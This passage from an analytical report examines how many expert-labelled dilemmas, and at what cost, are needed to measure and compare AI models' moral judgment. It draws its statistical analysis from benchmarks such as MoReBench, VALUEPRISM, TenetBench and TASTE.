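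The opposite conclusions received similar scores, as described earlier, and the three levels of quality received significantly different ones. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions told experts to leave important considerations and many of the people affected out of the weakest arguments, and rubrics award points for including both. The largest group of criteria, 39 percent, concerns identifying what is morally relevant. So the check shows that rubrics can tell a deliberately careless argument from a careful one, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell two good models apart.

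The other check used more dilemmas. Two experts each made 7,176 yes-or-no decisions about whether responses from three models met the criteria for 100 dilemmas. The kappa of 0.75 mentioned earlier comes from this check. An appendix gives a human expert's score on the same decisions as 74.9 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that averages accuracy on the "yes" and "no" answers. If that score compares the two experts with each other, and they said yes about equally often, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and it may be wise to treat 0.75 as the optimistic one.

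Each rubric must have at least 20 criteria. The average is 23 and the longest has 49, which suggests that many experts stopped soon after reaching the minimum. A higher minimum might have produced more considerations, or only more padding.

The MoReBench team plans to publish 500 of its 1,000 dilemmas and keep the other 500 private, so that developers can't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. This seems sensible, since a leaked test can become worthless, but it means that outside researchers can use only half of the dilemmas the experts labelled. All the published comparisons of models use the public half.

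### What 1,250 votes reveal about physicians' values

The physicians in VALUEPRISM often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of the votes. Depending on the pair, two physicians chose the same option in 38 to 82 percent of cases.

Kappa is low partly because the reviewers, by design, kept cases in which both options were medically reasonable. The main purpose of the votes is to infer what each physician values, and disagreement makes them more useful for this because unanimous votes could not have shown any differences between physicians.

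In each case, an option scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it violates and 0 on a value it leaves unaffected. The difference between the two options' scores shows how strongly the choice bears on that value. If one option promotes autonomy and the other violates it, the difference is 2. A logistic regression then finds the weights for the four values that best predict a physician's 50 choices, and a further step converts those weights into shares that add to 100 percent. Across the panel, autonomy got 44 percent, beneficence 29 percent, nonmaleficence 15 percent and justice 13 percent.

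The results for individuals are much less certain. Only 11 of the 25 physicians had weights that a statistical test could distinguish from equal weights. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, so at least some physicians have clear priorities. The other 14 may weigh the four values about equally, or they may have strong priorities that 50 yes-or-no choices are too few to reveal.

The same test found unequal priorities in 10 of 12 language models, but this doesn't show that models have firmer values than doctors. Each model answered every case ten times, and the test counted all ten answers as separate evidence even though they were mostly identical. Counting ten identical answers from a physician would also have made that physician's priorities look firmer.

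The shares also depend on how physicians marked the values in each case. Eight physicians who helped build the set later repeated the marking of which values each option promoted or violated, without seeing the original marks. On average, two physicians gave the same mark 59 percent of the time, and most disagreements were about whether a value was involved. When the researchers used these new marks, the most important value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. So VALUEPRISM gives better evidence about which models resemble this panel than about what any one model values most.

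### Starting from written rules

One way around the shortage of experts is to take the standard from a document. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 Russian-language codes of professional ethics, for auditors, notaries, nurses and others. A language model turned their clauses into 3,433 requests that a professional might make but that conflict with the code, such as asking for a document that leaves out something the client should know. Each request is paired with a harmless one set in the same situation, to detect models that refuse everything.

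Specialists wrote none of these requests. Three specialists rated 1,860 model responses and the requests behind them, and a fourth person settled the unresolved cases. Because the team chose the number of responses in advance to reach a certain precision, doubling the number of requests would not automatically double the specialists' work, though a new profession might need a new check. The four people still produced 6,396 sets of ratings, which would take about 213 hours at two minutes each.

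Of the 1,860 responses, 1,200 were answers to conflicting requests, but only 279 of those requests were different. The specialists rated the request as fully plausible for the profession in 99.5 percent of these 1,200 cases. They agreed less on whether a response broke the rule. All three gave the same answer 75 percent of the time, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance like kappa but is more reliable when one answer is very common. On the plausibility question, where nearly every rating was the same, kappa was zero for one pair of specialists who agreed 95 percent of the time.

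This approach measures something narrower. A code can forbid a notary from hiding a conflict of interest, but it usually doesn't specify what to do when two of the duties it imposes clash. Anichkov and colleagues could also use only 395 of 1,898 clauses, partly because many contain no definite rule and partly because a model can't break most rules just by writing a text. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, which test models against the company's own published rules, have a similar structure, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses.

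A large dataset can also cover some areas thinly. Of the 3,433 requests, 701 come from the code for pharmaceutical companies and only 24 from the code for private pension funds. Each usable clause produced almost nine requests on average, so many requests test the same rule in slightly different settings.

### 675 kinds of conflict

The number of dilemmas needed to cover conflicts between values depends on how many values, domains and levels of stakes are included. Ten values, such as honesty, kindness, autonomy and fairness, form 10 × 9 / 2, or 45, pairs. Honesty may outweigh kindness in a medical consultation but not at a dinner party, so the domain matters too, and five domains bring the total to 225 combinations. People may also judge a white lie differently from one that endangers a life. Including three levels of stakes gives 675 combinations, such as honesty against kindness in medicine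 with high stakes.

| Dilemmas | Average per cell | Empty cells if spread as evenly as possible | Expected empty cells if they fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 625 | 627 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 175 | 322 |
| 1,000 | 1.48 | 0 | 153 |
| 6,750 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A set of 50 dilemmas leaves more than 90% of the cells empty, even if no two share a cell. A set of 1,000 averages about one and a half dilemmas per cell, but if they fall at random, only about 12 cells will have five or more. Real sets are probably less even than a random spread, because some conflicts are easier to invent than others.

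Writing ten dilemmas for each cell would require 6,750 dilemmas. The 20 philosophers in the example would need nearly five years to write and review them. At the earlier estimate of $490 per usable rubric, a client would pay about $3.3 million. The score for a single cell would still be rough. If a model matched the experts' verdicts 70 percent of the time, the standard error on its ten dilemmas would be 14 percentage points.

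This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because one dilemma can involve several conflicts. The 50 cases in VALUEPRISM contain more than 100 conflicts between pairs of values, including 28 between autonomy and nonmaleficence and 12 between justice and nonmaleficence. If every dilemma in a set of 1,000 covered two pairs, the average would rise to about three per cell. But when a model chooses an option that serves two values at the expense of two others, we can't tell which value determined the choice.

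Evaluators also don't need to fill every cell if they only ask broad questions. Spread evenly, 1,000 dilemmas provide 22 for each pair of values, 200 for each domain and 333 for each level of stakes. In the analysis of TenetBench, 42 requests involved confidentiality. Averaged over 14 model configurations, responses avoided breaking the rule in 61 percent of these cases and 28 percent of the others. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 20 to 47 points, after accounting for requests that come from the same clause. A small sample can reveal a difference that large. But only eight requests involved abuse of power, which is too few to conclude much.

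Assumptions can further reduce the number of cases needed. If each value has the same weight in every conflict and domain, evaluators need to estimate only ten weights for a model with ten values, and they can use the tested combinations of conflict and domain to predict the untested ones. VALUEPRISM makes this kind of assumption, which is why 50 cases can produce a profile. But the assumption may be false in the situations that matter most. A model could respect patients' wishes in ordinary care and override them whenever a case mentions suicide. A single weight for autonomy would average these two behaviors, so it would not accurately describe either one.

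Breaking a set into categories can also make a difference look more certain than it is. Alongside its main set, MoReBench includes 150 dilemmas with rubrics that experts wrote according to five moral theories, with 30 dilemmas for each. Fourteen models averaged 66 on Kantian ethics, which judges the principle behind an act, and 58 on Aristotelian virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The difference was highly significant, but the test compared the models' average scores. If the 30 rubrics for virtue ethics happened to be stricter, all 14 models would have scored lower on them, and the test would have given the same result. Ruling this out would require more dilemmas, or rubrics for both theories on the same dilemmas, rather than more models.

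### When a few hard cases are enough

One might object that 50 dilemmas a thoughtful expert has chosen carefully are worth more than 1,000 that fill up a table. Philosophers try to refute a theory by looking for one case where it gives a terrible answer, not by sampling 1,000 situations at random. Medical ethics courses and law schools also teach through a small number of difficult cases.

A few cases are enough to support some conclusions. If a developer claims that its model never helps to deceive a patient, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, whatever the results in the other 674 cells. Hard cases can also expose a weakness in a method. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 published scenarios, and four of six models beat members of the public at identifying morally relevant features. In the second, they used 12 new scenarios with these features mixed in with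 irrelevant details. No model beat the public, and three did worse. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but 24 scenarios were enough to show that success on familiar, tidy cases doesn't guarantee success on messier ones.

A short list of dilemmas is also enough when evaluators only care about the dilemmas on it. For example, a hospital that wants to know how a model handles the 20 situations its ethics committee sees most often can test just those 20, because it isn't trying to generalize to others.

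The objection fails for claims about how often something happens. If a model mishandles 10 of 50 especially hard cases, nobody can conclude that it mishandles 20 percent of the dilemmas people bring to it, because those aren't selected for difficulty. A good result on hard cases also doesn't show that a model is safe elsewhere. A model could reason well about withdrawing life support and still tell a teenager's parents something she had shared in confidence. Claims about a model's general priorities, such as "it puts honesty above kindness", also need coverage because they apply to many situations.

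Some very difficult dilemmas might separate strong models better than ordinary dilemmas, on which every model does well. But the models' ranking can then depend on who chose the dilemmas. If the experts looked for cases that one particular model gets wrong, that model will rank too low. The hardest dilemmas can also be the least useful for scoring verdicts, because when physicians split evenly on a case, neither choice earns a meaningful point. They are better suited to rubrics, which can give credit for noticing what makes the case hard.

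A team with enough money for 300 dilemmas could spread 250 across the broad categories and let its experts choose the other 50 for difficulty. It would have to report the scores on the two sets separately, because a combined average would depend mostly on how many hard cases the team chose to include.

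## What differences between models a small set of dilemmas can detect

A set of 300 dilemmas may be enough for one comparison and far too small for another, depending on how large a difference the evaluator hopes to find and how much the scores would change with a different set of dilemmas.

### Standard errors for one model and for two

Suppose a model scores 1 on a dilemma if its choice matches the experts' verdict and 0 if it doesn't. If it matches on a share p of all possible dilemmas, its score on a single dilemma has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent dilemmas divides this variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

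SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70 percent agreement, this is 6.5 percentage points with 50 dilemmas and 1.4 points with 1,000.

When two models have answered the same dilemmas, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each dilemma, rather than calculating this error for each model and combining the two. Some dilemmas are harder than others for both models, and the subtraction removes this shared variation without requiring more dilemmas.

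The difference on one dilemma is +1 if only model A matches the experts, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of dilemmas on which exactly one model matches. The squared difference is 1 on those dilemmas and 0 on the rest, so its average is d. The variance is this average minus the square of the true gap g between the models, which gives

SE of the gap = √((d − g²) / n) ≈ √(d / n)

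when the gap is small. An evaluator who uses the 5 percent significance level accepts a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance pushes the measured gap above or below the true one, so the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger if the measured gap is to pass the threshold 80 percent of the time. The total is 2.8 standard errors:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

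| Dilemmas | Smallest detectable gap if d = 0.2 | Smallest detectable gap if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 15 points |
| 300 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 5 points |

A value of 0.3 seems reasonable for two fairly similar models. If one matched the experts 70 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, and their successes were unrelated, d would be 0.4. It will be lower if the models tend to fail on the same dilemmas. The earlier estimate of 300 dilemmas to detect a ten-point gap treated the two scores as independent. With paired scores and d at 0.3, about 235 are enough.

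A set that is too small can miss real gaps and exaggerate the ones it detects. If the true gap between two models is 5 points, a test with 100 dilemmas will detect it only about 15 percent of the time. A gap has to measure at least 11 points to be significant in a set of this size, so any significant gap the evaluator finds will look more than twice as large as it really is. If people publish only the significant results, readers will think models differ much more than they do.

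### The price of a detectable difference

Solving the formula for n gives the number of dilemmas needed, n = 7.85 × d / g². The costs below are based on d = 0.3 and the earlier estimates of $255 in expert pay for a reviewed rubric and $1,250 for a verdict from five experts who deliberate. They exclude rejected dilemmas and the vendor's fee.

| Gap to detect | Dilemmas needed | Pay for reviewed rubrics | Pay for deliberated verdicts |
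|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 59 | $15,000 | $74,000 |
| 10 points | 235 | $60,000 | $290,000 |
| 5 points | 940 | $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2 points | 5,900 | $1.5 million | $7.4 million |

With a payout share of 0.65 and an 80 percent yield, a client would pay about $460,000 for the 940 rubrics and $2.3 million for the 940 verdicts.

The rubric column is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes a response can only pass or fail each rubric. With partial credit, the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores replaces √d, which is 0.55 here. If two models' rubric scores typically differed by only 20 points on each dilemma, that standard deviation would be about 0.2, and detecting a 5-point gap would take around 126 dilemmas and cost about $32,000. A pilot with 30 or 40 dilemmas would give a rough estimate of the actual standard deviation before the team commits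 to the rest. A 5-point gain on a rubric also doesn't mean the same thing as a 5-point gain in agreement with a verdict, because a model could earn the rubric points by mentioning one more consideration in each answer while making exactly the same choices.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with continuous scores in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The calculation seems to contain an error, because the stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 instead of 1/9, which lowers the number to about 730. Either number is easy to reach with multiple-choice questions, but 1,000 reviewed rubrics would cost $255,000 in pay.

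Comparing two particular models on verdicts costs less if experts label only the dilemmas on which the models disagree. When a dilemma has two options and the models choose differently, exactly one of them matches the experts, so an evaluator can measure d before hiring anyone by running both models on unlabelled dilemmas. Dilemmas on which the models agree can't affect the gap between them. For a 5-point gap, experts would label about 280 of the 940 dilemmas, and the deliberating panel's pay would fall from $1.2 million to about $350,000. However, this method doesn't show how often either model is right overall, and a third model will disagree with the first two on dilemmas that have no label yet.

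Choosing the most informative questions can also shorten a test, sometimes greatly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to recover a model's score, which cut the cost of running the test by 97 to 99 percent.

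This mostly reduces the expense of testing models, so it is weak evidence against needing 940 dilemmas. The ten questions predict the score a model would get on the full benchmark, so someone has to write and label the full benchmark first. They also reproduce the full benchmark's errors. If a full set of 100 dilemmas happens to favor one model, ten well-chosen dilemmas will favor it too. The method is useful to a team that already has its labels and wants to test many new models.

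### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. In *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but show that with fewer than a few hundred, it usually produces error bars that are much too small.

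The problem is easiest to see near the top of the scale. If a model matches the experts on all 20 dilemmas about medical confidentiality, p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 100 to 100 percent, although 20 dilemmas can't prove that the model always matches the experts. A model whose true rate of agreement is 95 percent will match them on all 20 about 36 percent of the time, and over many repetitions its 95 percent interval will contain the true rate only 64 percent of the time.

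Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing these intervals with other frequentist or Bayesian methods that are just as easy to run. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard frequentist choice is the Wilson interval. It contains the true rates that would make the observed score unsurprising, using each candidate rate's own standard error instead of the one calculated from the observed score. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent. A simple Bayesian method that treats every true rate as equally likely before updating on the results gives almost the same interval. For a model that matches on 47 of 50, the usual interval runs from 87 to 101 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 98 percent.

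Using Wilson's interval instead of the usual one matters less near the middle of the scale. At 35 out of 50, the usual interval is 57 to 83 percent and Wilson's is 56 to 81 percent. So the correction is most important for claims such as "the model almost never deceives patients", which are also the claims a developer would most like to make.

When two models are compared on 50 dilemmas and d is 0.3, only the 15 dilemmas on which their results differ carry information about which model is better. An exact test treats these 15 as coin flips, so the better model has to win at least 12 of them to reach significance. Because 11 wins against 4 isn't enough, an error in one expert label can decide whether the difference is significant.

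### Why 23 criteria are not 23 dilemmas

Rubrics seem to make scores from a small set of dilemmas more precise. MoReBench averages 23 criteria per dilemma, so 100 dilemmas would produce about 2,300 yes-or-no results. If these results were independent and a model met 60 percent of the criteria, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point.

They aren't independent, because one response determines all 23. A model that overlooks the other patients waiting for a medicine will fail every criterion about fairness to them, and a long answer that covers everything will pass most of the list. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

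design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of criteria per dilemma and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two criteria on the same dilemma. With 23 criteria and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 22 × 0.2, or 5.4. Dividing 2,300 by 5.4 gives an effective sample size of about 430, so each rubric counts as slightly more than four independent criteria. The standard error is 2.4 points instead of 1.

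Writing longer rubrics barely reduces the standard error. Doubling the criteria from 23 to 46 raises the effective number of independent criteria from 4.3 to 4.6, and no number of added criteria can raise it above 1/ρ, which is five. The extra criteria may still make the rubric fairer or more complete, but a team that wants a smaller standard error should have the philosopher spend the next two hours on a new dilemma.

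The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, but data from Miller suggest it's sensible. Miller compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions, on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times as large in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large in MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, and only 1.1 times as large in RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. If we work backwards through the formula and ignore differences in group size, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

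An evaluator can account for the correlation between criteria without knowing ρ by averaging the criteria into one score per dilemma and calculating the standard error from those scores. If a model writes ten dilemmas from each of 100 seed questions, and dilemmas from the same seed also have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 1,000 dilemmas give about as much precision as 360 independent ones. The evaluator can account for this by treating each seed question as a group when calculating the standard error.

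### TASTE and its 92 pairs

A recent benchmark of research judgment has all of these problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced safety researchers do. It concerns the quality of research rather than moral values, but it also has no answer key, and the only available standard is what experts think. The team also spent a lot of effort on making a small number of labels as reliable as possible.

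The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that could have prompted it, and the team added some questions of its own. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might design and that nobody has thought to test for. After filtering, 45 questions remained. The model drafted 80 proposals for each, and rounds of automated and human selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total, each about 200 to 250 words long.

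Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, spending 90 minutes on every five questions, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed the same five questions for another 60 minutes and revised their scores.

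This adds up to about 90 hours, or ten minutes per researcher for each proposal. Baig and colleagues paid professional rates but don't give a figure. At the $90 median hourly rate for AI safety testing, the work would have cost about $8,100, or $88 for each of the 92 pairs in the final set. That is cheap for labels that involved discussion, partly because scoring proposals one at a time let the team build many pairs from few judgments.

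Each pair needed a label from a researcher who felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. Seventy-four of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions.

The filtering greatly increased agreement between researchers. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Among strongly confident labels after discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised it again, to 83 percent for proposals on the same question, based on only 18 comparisons.

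It's less clear how much of this to credit to the discussion. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell slightly after it, from 53 to 49 percent. Agreement rose only among the strongly confident labels, from 59 to 68 percent, and with around 60 to 75 comparisons on each side, a nine-point change could easily be due to chance. Transcripts suggest that the discussions did fix some mistakes, since 17 percent of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about what would work, and 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. That last group is the closest to a conflict of values, and discussion is least likely to resolve it. Filtering by confidence could therefore harm a set of value dilemmas if experts feel confident mainly about the easy ones.

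The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. They based this estimate on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the label, checking which proposal those scores favoured. They also report a more conventional figure of 83 percent, from the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

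Fable 5's 60 percent is 55 of 92 pairs correct. The standard error is 5.1 points, and the 95 percent interval, from 49.8 to 69.8, barely includes the 50 percent expected by chance. Wilson's interval, from 49.6 to 69.2, also includes it. Random guessing would get at least 55 pairs right about 4 percent of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed randomly and independently, at least one would have scored this high about half the time.

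The other scores also look very much like coin flips. They range from 41 to 60 percent, with an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Nineteen scores produced by coin flips would be expected to have a standard deviation of 5.2. So the ranking contains almost no information about which models have better judgment. Reliably separating two models with 92 pairs would require a gap of at least 16 points if d were 0.3, and about 20 if their choices were unrelated.

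There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs that combine different questions. It got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. The team thinks that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question, which the researchers had been told to ignore. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, but that is a difference of only three pairs.

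The pairs also aren't independent, so even the interval from 50 to 70 is too narrow. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, which together make up 40 of the 92 pairs. A model that misjudges one of these proposals can lose up to ten pairs, or 11 percentage points. Without these 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's score falls from 56 percent to 40. If the 92 pairs provided only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval around Fable 5's score would run from about 46 to 73 percent.

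The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92. One of them supplied 38, while four of the ten supplied none. A model's score therefore largely measures how well it predicts those two researchers' labels.

The evidence for a gap between models and researchers is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the models, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. A difference of 17 points would be significant if the pairs were independent. However, on the 52 pairs without the four frequent proposals, Baig and colleagues put researchers at about 70 percent and Fable 5 at 62, and 52 pairs are too few to distinguish an eight-point gap from zero.

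Seven of the 19 models scored below 50 percent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest at 41. With 92 pairs, random guessing is unlikely to produce a score only if that score is 39 percent or lower, so none of these results shows that a model's judgment is worse than guessing. They do suggest that these models fall short of the researchers' estimated 77 percent, because a model whose true rate of agreement with the labels was 77 percent would almost never score near 50.

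### Trends across model generations

Suppose agreement with the experts really rises by 2 points with each model generation, and an evaluator tests one model from each of five generations on the same dilemmas. The total rise from the first model to the last is 8 points.

The evaluator fits a straight line through the five scores. Its slope is a weighted sum of them, with weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, divided by 10. If any two of the models differ on a share d of dilemmas, the standard error of the slope is

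SE of the slope = √(d / (20 × n))

With d at 0.3 and 50 dilemmas, the standard error is 1.7 points per generation, almost as large as the trend. The evaluator would detect the trend only 21 percent of the time (the test's power). With 1,000 dilemmas, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the power rises to over 99 percent. About 290 dilemmas would be enough for the usual 80 percent power, compared with 370 to detect the same rise using only the first and last models.

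People who ask about trends usually also want to know which conflicts are improving. A model might become better at weighing honesty against kindness while becoming worse at weighing autonomy against safety, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Splitting the dilemmas equally by type of conflict reduces the power to detect the 2-point trend within any one type:

| Types of conflict | Power per type with 50 dilemmas in total | Power per type with 1,000 dilemmas in total |
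|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 21% | over 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| 10 | 7% | 37% |
| 45 (every pair of ten values) | 5% | 12% |

A test with 5 percent power detects a real difference no more often than it raises a false alarm, so its result is no help in telling models apart. The power figures for very small groups of dilemmas are approximate, but more exact figures would not make those groups more useful. In VALUEPRISM, fifty dilemmas were enough to establish clear priorities for only 11 of the 25 physicians.

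Testing many types also produces more false alarms. With ten types and no real trends, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant. A stricter threshold for each test can prevent this, but with 1,000 dilemmas in ten types, it lowers the power for each type from 37 percent to about 12 percent. Reaching 80 percent power in every type, even without the stricter threshold, would take about 2,900 dilemmas and $750,000 in pay for reviewed rubrics.

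Showing that models are improving faster on one kind of conflict than on another is even harder. If the set has two equal halves whose trends differ by 2 points per generation, the evaluator needs nearly 1,200 dilemmas, four times as many as for the overall trend. This is because each trend is estimated from only half the data, and the difference between them includes the error of both.

More dilemmas also can't remove every source of error. Each model has its own training data and quirks, so its true score won't lie exactly on the trend line. If models typically deviate from the line by 2 points, the power to detect the trend with 1,000 dilemmas falls from over 99 percent to about 77 percent, and no number of dilemmas could raise it above 88 percent. These figures assume that the evaluator knows how large the deviations typically are. An evaluator who had to estimate this from the same five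 models would detect the trend less than half the time. Testing more models then makes more sense than paying for more labels, and running another model on dilemmas that experts have already labelled costs very little.

A very small set of tasks can detect a trend if it is steep enough. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which is unrelated to TASTE, used eight tasks to measure how efficiently 20 models choose experiments in AI research. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. That interval corresponds to a 5-fold to 130-fold increase per year, so the rate is very imprecise, but the direction is clear. Agreement with experts on value dilemmas can't grow like this because it can't exceed 100 percent, and a model that starts at 70 percent can gain at most 30 points.

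## More experts per dilemma or more dilemmas

The sample sizes so far assume that each dilemma has one label and that the label is right. A team that doubts its labels can pay several experts to label each dilemma or spend the same money on labels for new dilemmas. Which is better depends mostly on how much a dilemma costs to prepare and how much experts disagree about it.

### The best number of experts

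Suppose each expert names the preferred action, and a model's score on a dilemma is the share of experts who chose the same action as the model. The gap between two models on a dilemma is the difference between their shares. If k experts label each of n dilemmas, and for now no expert labels more than one dilemma, then

variance of the average gap = V_b / n + V_w / (n × k)

cost = n × (a + k × c)

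where:

- V_b is the between-dilemma variance, or how much the gap would vary from one dilemma to the next if every qualified expert had voted.
- V_w is the within-dilemma variance, or how much the gap on one dilemma depends on which expert the team happened to ask.
- a is the cost of preparing a dilemma before any expert labels it.
- c is the cost of one expert's label.

A budget of M dollars pays for M / (a + k × c) dilemmas. Substituting this for n gives

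variance = (V_b + V_w / k) × (a + k × c) / M

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. The term k × c × V_b grows as the team adds experts, and the term a × V_w / k shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √((a / c) × (V_w / V_b))

For example, suppose a dilemma costs $100 to write and check, and an expert paid $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to judge it, which costs $25. Suppose also that the two models choose differently on 30 percent of dilemmas, and that on each of those, 80 percent of experts would favour the same model. On such a dilemma, one expert's verdict counts as +1 or −1 for model A, and the average over all experts is +0.6 or −0.6. The between-dilemma variance is therefore 0.6², or 0.36, and the remaining 0.64 is within-dilemma variance. The 30 percent scales both parts equally, so it cancels. The best k is √(4 × 0.64 / 0.36),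 or about 2.7 experts.

With $60,000 to spend, the options look like this:

| Experts per dilemma | Dilemmas | Standard error of the gap | Smallest detectable gap in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 400 | 2.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 343 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 267 | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 171 | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 25 | 83 | 3.7 points | 10.5 points |

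Using two to five experts per dilemma gives nearly the same precision, so the team needs only rough estimates of the variances. Using a large panel on a few dilemmas, however, is an expensive mistake.

The best number of experts per dilemma, k, depends on the cost of a dilemma. If a language model drafts dilemmas for $5 each, the formula gives 0.6, so the team should use one expert per dilemma and buy more dilemmas. If each dilemma is a real hospital case that costs $400 to anonymise and write up, the formula gives about five experts. Disagreement among experts also raises k. The kappa of 0.244 among VALUEPRISM's physicians suggests that the variance within dilemmas is about three times the variance between them, which gives 3.5 experts at the prices in the example.

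Rubrics are a different case because the label costs more than the dilemma. Screening a model-written draft dilemma costs $25 and a reviewed rubric costs $255, so a second independent rubric on the same dilemma would be hard to justify unless rubric writers differed from one another far more than dilemmas do. This supports MoReBench's choice of one writer per dilemma.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) provides some direct evidence for spreading labels over more items. It simulated fixed budgets on conversations that several people had labelled. Spreading the labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. In one collection, the first additional label on an item improved predictions of the other labels by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and the second by only 0.221. The paper does not claim that these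 findings hold beyond its own collections.

### What wrong labels do to the sample size

The formula treats disagreement as variation around an average opinion. Many evaluators want to go further and learn which model is right more often, and by that standard an expert's verdict can be wrong.

If a two-option label is wrong with probability e, independently of the models' errors, then every true gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2e. On a dilemma that only model A gets right, a correct label puts A one point ahead of B and a wrong label puts B one point ahead of A, so A's expected lead falls from 1 to (1 − e) − e. The noise stays the same because the models still disagree on the same share of dilemmas. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)².

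| Wrong labels | Measured size of a true 5-point gap | Growth in sample | Dilemmas needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 1.0 times | 940 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 1.2 times | 1,160 |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 1.6 times | 1,470 |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 2.8 times | 2,600 |
| 30% | 2.0 points | 6.3 times | 5,900 |
| 40% | 1.0 point | 25 times | 24,000 |

A team can reduce the effect of expert errors by asking three experts about each dilemma and taking the majority verdict. If each expert is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. The team then needs 1,500 dilemmas instead of 2,600, but it needs 4,500 verdicts instead of 2,600.

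Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that when the labeling budget is large enough, the best way to find the better of two models is to collect one label per item and use as many items as possible. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception.

The theorem assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing, which is much less true of good dilemmas than of photographs. At $100 per dilemma and $25 per verdict, the single-label design costs $327,000 and the three-expert design $263,000. The two cost the same when preparing a dilemma costs about 1.7 times as much as a verdict. Above that ratio, three experts are cheaper, which is consistent with the allocation formula. Dorner and Hardt list this exception and another for evaluators who care about a model's exact accuracy and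 not just the ranking. They still recommend collecting several labels per item on a small pilot set to find ambiguous instructions.

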